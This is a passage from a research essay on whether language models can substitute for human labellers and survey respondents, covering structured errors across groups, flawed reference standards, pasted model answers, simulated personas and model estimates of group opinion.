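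The researchers then tested whether the errors varied with interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, education, income and sex. ChatGPT's errors varied with these characteristics in ten of the 19 codes. For comparison, the researchers trained small classifiers on the sociologists' codes. The classifiers' errors varied this way in only one code, about what one would expect by chance in 19 tests.

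ChatGPT's labels changed the findings on low educational ambition. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed it more often than hosts, and there was no clear difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters. ChatGPT's codes did not show the difference between refugees and hosts, and they showed parents of sons expressing low ambition more often than parents of daughters. When the researchers used their own classifiers to extend the sociologists' coding to more interviews, they found weak evidence that parents of daughters expressed it more often. A researcher with only ChatGPT's labels could have published a claim about parents' ambitions for their sons that the interviews don't support.

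Pita suggests that the model was responding to wording that happens to differ between groups, rather than to refugee status or a child's sex itself. His argument that the success of the purpose-built classifiers rules out task difficulty as an explanation seems too strong. The classifiers had learned from hundreds of interviews how these sociologists applied their codes, while ChatGPT had only a definition and four examples. Some of what counts as ChatGPT's error may be a different reading of a vague concept, but that wouldn't explain why its reading differs from the sociologists' more for some groups than for others.

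The version that Ashwin and colleagues published in 2025 also covers Llama 3 and reaches the same conclusion. They point out that a researcher needs expert codes to find out whether a model's errors are structured, and may then do better to train a small classifier on those codes than to use the language model. It is unclear how well this advice holds for current models. A newer model would very likely score higher overall, but its remaining errors could still be more common in some groups than in others, so the researcher would still have to compare error rates between the groups in the study.

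### Mistakes that people and models share

When the fact is hard to check, researchers often validate a model by comparing its labels with people's. This works only if the people and the model don't tend to make the same mistakes. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) were able to test this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* because they had both human judgements and a recorded outcome.

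One study used 964 four-minute speed dates between undergraduates. After the event, each student said which partners they wanted to exchange contact details with, and 23% of the pairs matched. GPT-4 read the transcripts and rated how likely each pair was to match. Four people did the same for a random 500 of the transcripts, and another group watched the dates on video.

GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with actual matches, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings of people who read transcripts had a correlation of 0.13, and those of people who watched the videos had a correlation of 0.31. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the human judges' ratings, at between 0.21 and 0.35 depending on the question and which judges were used. If the researchers had validated the model only against people and never learned who matched, its correlation would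 have looked two to three times as high.

Much of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human judges seems to have come from shared assumptions about what attraction sounds like. Both gave higher ratings to conversations with a positive tone, but a positive tone had almost no relationship with matching (0.05). Both gave lower ratings to conversations with words like "no" and "never", although pairs who used them were slightly more likely to match. Talk of money was one of the better signs that a pair would not match, but neither took it into account.

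GPT-4 predicted matches as well as the people who read the transcripts. Adding its ratings to the daters' own stated intentions slightly improved the prediction, while adding the readers' ratings did not. The readers were better than GPT-4 at predicting how the daters themselves had rated the date. From transcripts alone, their average correlation with those ratings was 0.33, while GPT-4's ranged from 0.13 to 0.23.

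Shared mistakes also weaken majority votes. If a model and two people all mistake cheerful conversations for successful ones, their three votes carry little more information than one, even if neither person copied an AI's answer.

Studies that report only agreement therefore don't show whether the labels are accurate. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) compared six models with human raters on ten tasks from software research. On some tasks, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For example, on judging whether a variable's name fits its value, average agreement was 0.49 between people and models and 0.52 between people. On other tasks, the models' agreement with people was much lower than agreement between people. Ahmed and colleagues found that where the models agreed with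 one another, the models usually agreed with people too, and suggest using agreement between models to decide which tasks to give to a model.

Checking whether models agree is a sensible, cheap first screen, because a task on which good models disagree is a poor candidate for substitution. But agreement between models can't reveal an error that all of them make, and the speed-dating results suggest that adding people doesn't always reveal it either. One of the ten tasks was to judge whether a change to a program had resolved a warning from an automatic checking tool. A buyer could run the tool again, which would give better evidence than agreement among models or people.

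### When the reference standard is wrong

A reference standard is the set of answers researchers use to score labels as right or wrong. It's often a set of human labels, and it contains mistakes. Suppose a standard is right on 90% of yes-or-no items. A model that is right on 96%, and whose errors are unrelated to the standard's, will match it on only about 87%. A model that has learned the standard's mistakes can match it on every item, and so get a higher score, while being right on only 90%.

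This can happen unintentionally. A developer may train and test a model on different parts of the same dataset, whose labels all follow the same questionable conventions. Or the crowd workers who supply the reference labels may have pasted in a model's answers, so that model scores high because its labels are compared with its own output.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can affect a claim that AI helps. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged all the images twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI assistant. The assistant was an image classifier rather than a language model, and it had been trained on other images from the same public collection as the X-rays. The researchers chose the 50 X-rays so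 that the assistant would agree with the public labels on only 70% of them.

The students' accuracy was 60.4% without the assistant and 65.3% with it, scored against the collection's own labels. The odds of a correct answer were 1.23 times as high with the assistant, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). On its own, this would look like good evidence that the assistant helped.

The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the same images without seeing the public labels. The usual scale runs from 0 to 4, where 0 means no osteoarthritis, 1 means doubtful signs, and 2 or more means osteoarthritis is present. The researchers had excluded images that the public labels graded as 1, but the panel gave that grade to 23 of the 50. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a smaller gain that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).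 Even the higher figure is only 3 percentage points above the 77.8% that a student would have scored by answering "osteoarthritis" every time.

Most of the original improvement came from the 23 images that the panel of three specialists couldn't classify. Seeing the assistant's answer raised accuracy, measured against the public labels, by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. On the 23 doubtful images, it mostly moved students towards the public labels. That counts as learning to read X-rays only if those labels were right, which the specialists couldn't confirm from the same images.

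The assistant may still have helped. Every scoring gave a result in its favour, although the benefit almost disappeared (a factor of 1.02) when the researchers counted all the doubtful images as healthy. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 27 images. Under the panel's grades, the plausible effects range from slight harm to an increase of about 45% in the odds of a correct answer, and the original estimate falls within that range. Two secondary tests found a small but statistically significant gain on those images.

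It also doesn't show that the panel was right and the public labels wrong. Before discussing the images, the panel's members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-point scale (a kappa of 0.18) and moderately on whether osteoarthritis was present (0.38). When Baltay and colleagues scored the 27 clear images against the public labels, they got about the same estimate as with the panel's grades. The gain shrank mainly because the doubtful images dropped out, and much less because labels changed.

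A claim that AI help makes raters more accurate is incomplete without the standard used to measure accuracy. The claim is weakest when the assistant learned from the same source as the answer key, because it can then raise scores by passing that source's habits on to raters. Reporting the gain separately for items on which experts agree and items on which they don't would reveal much of this problem. The choice of standard can also affect other findings. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate than others when scored against the public labels, but the association reversed and was no longer significant when they were scored against the panel's grades.

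In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve economics paper, Hansen (2026) notes that human labellers get tired, change their approach partway through and may secretly use a model. She therefore proposes a test that needs no human labels. A model labels a text, for example as "negative", and then writes new texts from that label. The label passes if the new texts are close enough in meaning to the original.

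Two further requirements guard against a model that is merely consistent with itself. The model must be able to recover a label from a text it wrote to fit that label, and its texts for different labels must differ clearly in meaning. Larger and more recent models meet these requirements more often. Hansen acknowledges that a model would still pass if it consistently swapped "positive" and "negative" both when reading and when writing, but she considers this very unlikely.

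For labels such as sentiment, where the text contains most of the evidence, that may be right. The test is much less useful when the fact lies outside the text. Suppose a Democratic senator tweets a Bible verse and a model labels the author a Republican. If the model is then asked to write tweets by a Republican, it might well produce some that quote the Bible. Those would resemble the original, so the false label could pass unless someone checked the senator's party registration.

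## What is lost when a model answers for people

Buyers usually collect response labels to estimate the distribution of reactions in a stated population at a stated time. If the buyer chooses raters at random from that population and they answer honestly, each answer is a random draw from that distribution. One answer is very little evidence about the distribution, but as the buyer adds raters, the share who answer "offensive", for example, gets closer to the true share in the population.

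When a rater pastes in a model's answer, that answer doesn't depend on how the rater reacted, and it would probably have been the same if the buyer had recruited somebody else, so it isn't a sample of people's reactions. It may still be a good guess at the most common reaction, but a hundred copies of that guess don't show how common the reaction is or who has it.

### A comment that divides two groups

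Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and group B the other 20%. A comment offends 20% of group A and 70% of group B, so it offends 30% of the population. The buyer recruits a large sample in the same proportions, but 40% of the raters in each group paste in a model's answer, "not offensive". Only the other 60% report their own reactions, so each measured rate is 60% of the true one: 12% in group A, 42% in group B and 18% overall. The measured gap between the groups is 30 points, while the true gap is 50.

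More generally, if a share *s* of raters paste, and a share *m* of the pasted answers are "offensive", then:

measured rate = (1 − *s*) × true rate + *s* × *m*

This assumes that the raters who paste would otherwise have answered like the rest of their group. If *s* and *m* are the same in both groups, the last term cancels out of the gap between them, and the gap is multiplied by 1 − *s* whatever the model answers.

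| | Nobody pastes | 40% of each group paste "not offensive" | 40% of each group paste "offensive" | Half of group A, and nobody in B, paste "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 12% | 52% | 10% |
| Group B | 70% | 42% | 82% | 70% |
| Overall | 30% | 18% | 58% | 22% |
| Gap | 50 points | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Majority label, all raters | Not offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
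| Majority label, group B | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

The damage from pasting depends on which statistic the buyer uses. In the original example, the majority label for all raters is "not offensive" with or without the pasting, so a buyer who wants one label per comment loses nothing. A buyer who wants the overall rate gets a figure 12 points too low, and one who wants to know what most of group B thinks gets the wrong answer. The pasting would also make the dataset look more reliable, because two randomly chosen raters would disagree 30% of the time instead of 42%.

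The majority label stayed the same because the model happened to agree with the majority. If it had answered "offensive", the label would have flipped. The gap can also widen. In the last column, 40% of all raters still paste the model's answer, but they all belong to group A, and the gap grows to 60 points.

Recruiting more people doesn't help. With 1,000 raters and the original pattern of pasting, the buyer's 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 20%, well below the true 30%.

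### The link to the population

Some participants in Xu and Malkin's drone survey probably pasted answers from a model. As an attention check, Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153. About 40% of those others named someone who mattered to them personally, such as a grandmother or a close friend. The suspected users presumably have such people in their lives too, but many of their answers don't mention them.

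The same 46 people differed from the rest on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules for handling the data. Xu and Malkin couldn't rule out careless clicking, so these answers may not be the opinions of a language model. The platforms could also explain the differences, since nearly all of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the others from Prolific.

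If a model's answers represent any population, it is a blend of the people whose writing was used to train it, altered by the developer's later changes. That blend will resemble some populations more than others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. The same amount of pasted model answers might therefore distort a survey more in one country than in another.

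### The spread of answers

Early models gave answers that barely varied. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of the participants. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because separate runs gave nearly identical answers, even to questions about politics or moral philosophy.

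Newer studies give the model a different persona, or description of a person, for each answer. The answers then vary more, though usually still less than people's answers do. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the standard deviation of simulated and human answers in four public datasets. In three of them, the typical simulated standard deviation was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human one. In the fourth, a survey about the 2016 US election, it was 99%.

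A model may have seen published survey results in training, so the cleanest test uses answers that don't exist yet. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in the Baltimore area for *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026, and the researchers registered its predictions before anyone had taken the new survey. When 1,161 residents took it, the variance of their answers averaged 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a predicted 0.06.

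A buyer could try to fix this by training the model until its answers spread as widely as people's. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that others had trained in this way on human survey answers. After the training, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how a given person would differ from the average on a given question. A buyer who wants to relate answers to other facts about the raters needs the right answers from the right people, as well as the right spread. If a survey's answers were shuffled among its participants, each question's average and spread would stay the same, but no one could then use the survey to find out whether parents take more offence than other people.

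In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) asked two models to answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The attributes in the personas, such as country and personal values, accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

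People who share a profile still differ for reasons the profile doesn't include, but the models gave something close to the typical answer for that profile. Asking the models again didn't restore the missing differences, because variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that their profiles didn't explain.

In all these simulations, the researchers told the model whose answer to give. Pasted answers usually lack this advantage, because a rater who copies a question into a chatbot probably doesn't include a detailed description of themselves. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the answers from a model given a full persona explained 4.4% of the variation in how people differed from the average, compared with 0.1% when the persona was empty.

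Using several models doesn't necessarily restore the spread of human answers either. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) compared how three native Nepali speakers and three current models labelled the stance, motive, values and emotion in 300 YouTube comments about migration from Nepal. When the models had to pick a label every time, they agreed with one another more than the native speakers did (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, against 0.55). But the native speakers judged that 39% of the comments took no position on migration, and the models gave those comments a position anyway.

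Allowing the models to answer "none" fixed most of this, so the instructions had been as much at fault as the models. With that option, the models matched the labels that two native speakers agreed on about as well as the third native speaker did.

### Differences between groups

Most datasets have too few raters per item to show how groups differ. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one designed to show these differences. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. About a third of all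 ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

The groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other. White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. However, Latine raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of inter-rater reliability. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, so these results are weak evidence about the wider population, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be error rather than sincere difference of opinion. Researchers couldn't study these differences at all in a dataset with only one safety label per conversation.

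Each conversation also had a label from a trust and safety expert, which differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in nearly all of these disagreements. A model that copied the expert perfectly would therefore be a poor substitute for the raters, even if it were ideal for enforcing a safety policy.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models can stand in for members of a group. They collected written answers from 3,200 people with 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity and took 100 answers per question.

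On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of the people they imitated. Across 100 answers on a five-point rating scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the points. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its answers incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

The models also tended to answer the way outsiders imagine a group would, particularly for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Answering as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its views on immigration were partly due to being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text that seldom identifies its author, so much of the text linked to a group was written by people outside it. They attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards likely text over unlikely text.

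These results matter less for ordinary labelling than for opinion surveys. When the task was to say whether a message was toxic, Wang and colleagues found no tendency for the models to answer like outsiders, because people's answers and the models' answers both varied little with identity. They considered this kind of labelling among the more acceptable uses they studied. But they tested toxicity labelling on only three messages, and other messages might divide people more.

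The models dated from 2023, and the newer ones that Suchecki and Florès tested have a further problem. On a common scale, the personas produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. A simulated group can therefore be both too uniform and too different from other groups. A model given no description of the rater gives much the same answer for everyone, which shrinks the gap between groups, as in the two-group example, but a model given a description may exaggerate the gap.

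### New content and changing norms

Buyers often want labels for new things, such as this month's slang or a product that nobody has used yet. People can react to these as soon as they encounter them, while a model has to extrapolate from what people wrote about other things.

The extrapolation can be accurate. In the Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and actual average answers to the 22 new questions. The simulation also ranked the questions well by how much city residents differed from county residents (0.88) and how much Black residents differed from White residents (0.68). It failed for conservatives and liberals (0.08), but they differed so little that the rankings from two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35.

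Some individual predictions were far off. The simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the previous 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. It predicted that people walked a few times a week, when the typical answer was closer to a few times in the past month. It also predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a clearly shorter time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the other direction. The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning may explain this. A researcher relying on the simulation would have reported a racial difference that the real data didn't show, and nothing in the simulated data would have looked odd.

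Pasted model answers can also hide changes in norms between repeated surveys. Suppose the share of people who find a certain word offensive rises from 20% to 40% over five years. If 40% of raters paste a model's answer of "not offensive" in both surveys, the measured share rises from 12% to 24%, and the buyer sees only 12 points of the 20-point rise. If nobody pastes in the first survey and half of the raters do in the second, the measured share is 20% both times and the change disappears. A newer model might have picked up the new norm and changed its answer, but then the measured trend would partly reflect when its developer released it.

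### Judgements of right and wrong

The strongest evidence that a model can answer for people comes from moral judgements. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios, such as stealing a parking space, with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. But they warned that a model can act "as only a single participant" and captures averages better than variation.

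A high correlation shows that the model puts acts in roughly the right order, but the ratings themselves can still be wrong. If people rate four acts at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on average, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though every model rating is twice the human average.

Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people (summarised in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. A buyer who used these labels to filter by a threshold, such as removing everything rated worse than −3, would remove too much.

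Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other only 16, while the average human ratings took 57 different values. This difference is less damning than it sounds, because averages can fall between the points of a scale and one person rating 60 situations might well use only nine scores too. But it does support the view that a model resembles one participant more than a sample.

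The newest comparison is more favourable to the models. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 people who matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the scenarios were newly written, so the models couldn't have seen them. Four models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 to 0.97 overall, and at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios. Overall, GPT-5 didn't tend to rate acts as better or worse than people did.

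That last result is compatible with Grizzard's, because if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, the errors can cancel out to an average difference of zero. GPT-5's typical error was about one point on a scale from −4 to 4, while the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only about a quarter of a point. Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model, had a mean squared error a little over half of GPT-5's, although GPT-5's ratings correlated most strongly with people's. The models' errors were also larger on scenarios that people disagreed about, which is often where a buyer most needs human ratings.

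When the researchers asked a model for its own rating 500 times, the spread of its answers poorly matched the spread of human ratings. Asking the model to describe the spread of human ratings usually worked better, but the model is then predicting how people would respond instead of answering in a rater's place.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 scenarios in ways that changed their meaning, and the models' ratings then matched people's much less closely. The 2026 paper argues that some of the new versions made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". After adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario and how much they disagreed about it, the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Nonsensical wording explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. The adjusted drop was still 0.44 points,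 and with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the true drop could be anything from zero to about one point.

### Human panels are flawed too

Defenders of substitution can fairly reply that the comparison so far assumes an ideal sample of people, which nobody has. Many people on online panels do the tasks badly. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 15% of their raters. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were still worthless, including "traffic jam" in answer to a question about combining data.

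Careless answers can distort the results as much as pasted ones. If 40% of raters in the two-group example click at random, the measured rates are 32% and 62%, and the gap shrinks to 30 points, as it did when they pasted.

Random clicking is easier for a buyer to correct than pasted model answers. It pulls the share of people recorded as offended by each comment towards 50%, which leaves the comments in the right order. Model answers raise that share for some comments and lower it for others, which can change the order. Suppose one comment offends 45% of people and another offends 20%, and 40% of raters paste a model's answers, which are "not offensive" for the first and "offensive" for the second. The measured rates are then 27% and 52%, so the milder comment appears much more offensive. If those raters had clicked randomly instead, the rates would be 47% and 32%.

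An unrepresentative panel is also easier to correct for than pasted answers. If half of the panel belongs to group B instead of a fifth, the raw rate is 45%, but weighting the groups by their true sizes brings it back to 30%. This works because the answers within each group are genuine. If 40% of each group had pasted "not offensive", the same weighting would give 18%. However, weighting can't make up for a group missing from the panel, and it assumes that panel members react like others in their group.

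The differences between people's answers are mostly stable. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average persisted. The other 39% was noise, which largely averages out over many raters.

The reply is strongest when the alternative is a very small panel, which is what many buyers have. One honest rater's answer is right on average but tells the buyer little about a population. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. A single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings. A buyer with three raters per comment might therefore learn more from the model, but only by asking it about the group, which a rater who pastes in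 "Do you find this comment toxic?" does not do.

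## Using a model to estimate how a group would respond

A person or a model can estimate how a group would respond, for example by answering "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" This group estimate differs from a direct rating, in which a person reports their own reaction. A model's group estimate can be close to the truth or far from it, whether or not the model has any reaction of its own.

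Amin and colleagues use this difference to make the strongest case for models as a source of response labels. They define the target as the average direct rating across everyone in the group, which for a yes-or-no question is the share who would say yes. Nobody can observe this average directly, but a panel of raters can estimate it by sampling, and a model can estimate it from what it learned in training. The buyer can then compare the expected errors of the two estimates.

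### Bias, variance and correlated errors

Amin and colleagues measure error by squaring the difference between an estimate and the true share. For the average of *k* estimates:

expected squared error = *b*² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V*/*k*

Here *b* is the bias, the average difference between the estimates and the true share. *V* is the variance of a single estimate, and *c* is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates. Only the last term shrinks as the buyer adds estimates, so the squared bias and the part of the variance that comes from shared errors remain.

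Ratings from a random sample of the group have no bias and no correlated errors, but each one has high variance. Suppose a comment offends 30% of a group. Estimating that share from one person's answer gives 1 for a "yes", which is off by 0.7, or 0 for a "no", which is off by 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. It falls to 0.042 for the mean of five ratings and 0.0042 for the mean of fifty.

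Suppose a model always estimates 50%, which is 20 points too high. Its estimates have no variance, so its squared error is 0.04. That is much smaller than the expected squared error from asking one person, about the same as from asking five, and much larger than from asking fifty. Running the model fifty times would leave its error at 0.04.

How many people a model can match depends on how wrong it is and how divided the group is.

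| Model's error | Squared error | Direct ratings needed to match it if the comment offends 30% | Direct ratings needed if it offends 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 84 | 19 |

When hardly anyone minds a comment, asking a few people is enough to show that, so a model must be very accurate to be useful. A model is more useful for comments that people disagree about, provided its error is no larger on them.

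A buyer can also average the five people's result with the 20-point model's estimate, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.02, half that of either alone.

The formula also explains why people's group estimates can be worse than their direct ratings. People who guess how others would react may share the same misconceptions, so adding more guesses soon stops helping. Amin and colleagues found that people tended to underestimate the share of a group who would call a comment toxic. They did worse when guessing about a group they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed what men would say.

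The researchers suggest that two errors add up. Someone estimating a group's response may know few of its members, and may also project their own standards onto them. If each error lowers the estimate by 10 points, the estimate is 20 points too low, and the squared error is four times what either would produce alone. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't measure the two errors separately.

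### How many people a model is worth

The main experiment used 120 online comments. An average of about 55 women and 54 men in the United States rated each one directly, and the share of each group who called it toxic served as the true value. Other people and a range of language models estimated those shares without seeing the ratings. Amin and colleagues also collected direct ratings from non-binary people, but only about 15 per comment, so the true values for that group are much less certain.

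For all three groups, one estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison had a lower error than one person's estimate of the group's response. The earlier finding that one model estimate was about as accurate as three to five direct ratings comes from this experiment and concerns women's reactions.

An older study, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), gave a less favourable result. It compared GPT-4's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations with the average of 112 people's ratings, using the DICES data described earlier. GPT-4's correlation with that average was 0.59, higher than the median rater's 0.51 but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

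GPT-4's disagreements with the raters followed a pattern. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for advice, such as medical or legal advice, and got a harmless-looking reply. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters considered safe, and 15 of these mostly involved stereotypes or a chatbot that failed to condemn a hateful remark. These disagreements are biases in the formula's sense, so running GPT-4 more times wouldn't remove them.

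The newest measurements are for opinion surveys. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked sixteen models to estimate the share of a population that would choose each answer. It counts a model as worth *r* respondents if the model's average squared error equals that of an estimate from *r* randomly chosen people. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, they were worth between 7 and 49.

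These figures are higher than three to five, but the questions and models are different, so they don't show how far toxicity estimates have improved. They are also averages over very uneven results. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and that model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents in survey programmes covering populations less well represented online, such as Afrobarometer's.

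Combining models hardly helped. On the older questions, the best combination was worth about 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best single model, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, the sixteen models together would have been worth 207 respondents.

### Narrow groups and differences between groups

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse on groups that appear less often in their training data, and their results mostly supported this. Using the DICES ratings, they asked 16 models about college-educated people, then college-educated women, then college-educated Black or Latina women. The models' error rose at each step, and was also generally higher for less common racial groups.

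But a narrower group isn't always harder to estimate. Several models did better on young men with no more than a high-school education than on young people in general. The researchers suggest that models may have learned more about this group than its size implies. A buyer therefore can't predict a model's error just by counting the attributes that define the group.

A low error also doesn't show that a model distinguishes between groups. If men and women react similarly to most comments, a model can score well by giving the same estimate for both. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated difference between two groups rose and fell with the actual difference across comments.

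Group members' estimates of the difference between women and men correlated at 0.27 with the actual difference, and the best model's correlated at 0.34, which was not significantly higher. For men and non-binary people, group members reached 0.31, while three of the models reached only 0.05 to 0.08. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people at its lower reasoning settings but not at its highest. This evidence for a human advantage is only suggestive, because the researchers tested 19 models and the significant differences had p-values of 0.02 to 0.03. Neither people nor models could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, which were very small.

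Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latinx raters would find more unsafe than White raters did. Newer models still do poorly for some groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model preserves the judgement that a pool of raters shares. On the same conversations, four models passed when the test included all the raters, but three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all 13 groups.

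### Reasoning about the rule or about the readers

Amin and colleagues found that having models write out their reasoning before answering sometimes made group estimates worse. The reasoning text suggests this happened because the models tended to stop estimating how people would react and start judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that the insult wasn't aimed at non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but 89% did. The model had replaced a descriptive question with something like a prescriptive one, the reverse of what the control group did in the hate speech experiment described earlier.

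For the models whose reasoning the researchers inspected, this drift lowered the estimates, which helped a model whose estimates had been too high. Without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 8B gave an average estimate of 79% for non-binary people, when the true average was 63%. Its error fell when it reasoned.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with hate speech, emotion and chatbot preference labels. It compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer. On items that divided the raters, the reasoning versions estimated the split better in only 18% of comparisons. But asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons.

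The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than whether it reasons at all. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models consider how a text might affect someone with the rater's background before predicting that person's answer. Compared with giving the model the background alone, this reduced the error for the whole population from 0.132 to 0.128 with prompting and from 0.095 to 0.075 with further training. It didn't reduce the error for separate demographic groups.

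The wording of the request makes a more consistent difference. Ni and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the share of people who would give a label. They either asked a model for the share directly or asked it for the label ten times and counted the answers. On items that divided the raters, asking for the share directly gave the better estimate in 98% of comparisons.

### Predicting a particular person's answer

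Some developers claim that a model, often called a "digital twin", can stand in for a named individual as well as a group. Predicting an individual's response is much harder than estimating a group's, and a model can fail at it while still getting a good average score. If a comment offends 30% of a group, predicting "not offended" for every member is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual members.

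Ahn and colleagues compared models with this kind of baseline on four datasets. In each, a model predicted a person's answers from a description of that person, while the baseline used the average of other participants' answers to the same question. The baseline was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which needs real answers to the question, but it shows how little we can learn about individuals from a high accuracy score.

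In the same study, a model's predictions captured about 10% of the lasting differences between people's answers to a particular question, whereas the same person's answer from an earlier survey captured 58%. The model did much better on questions about policies than on other questions, so the result depends partly on whether the description it is given contains anything relevant.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, in many of its tests with personality questionnaires, the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default, even when the average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

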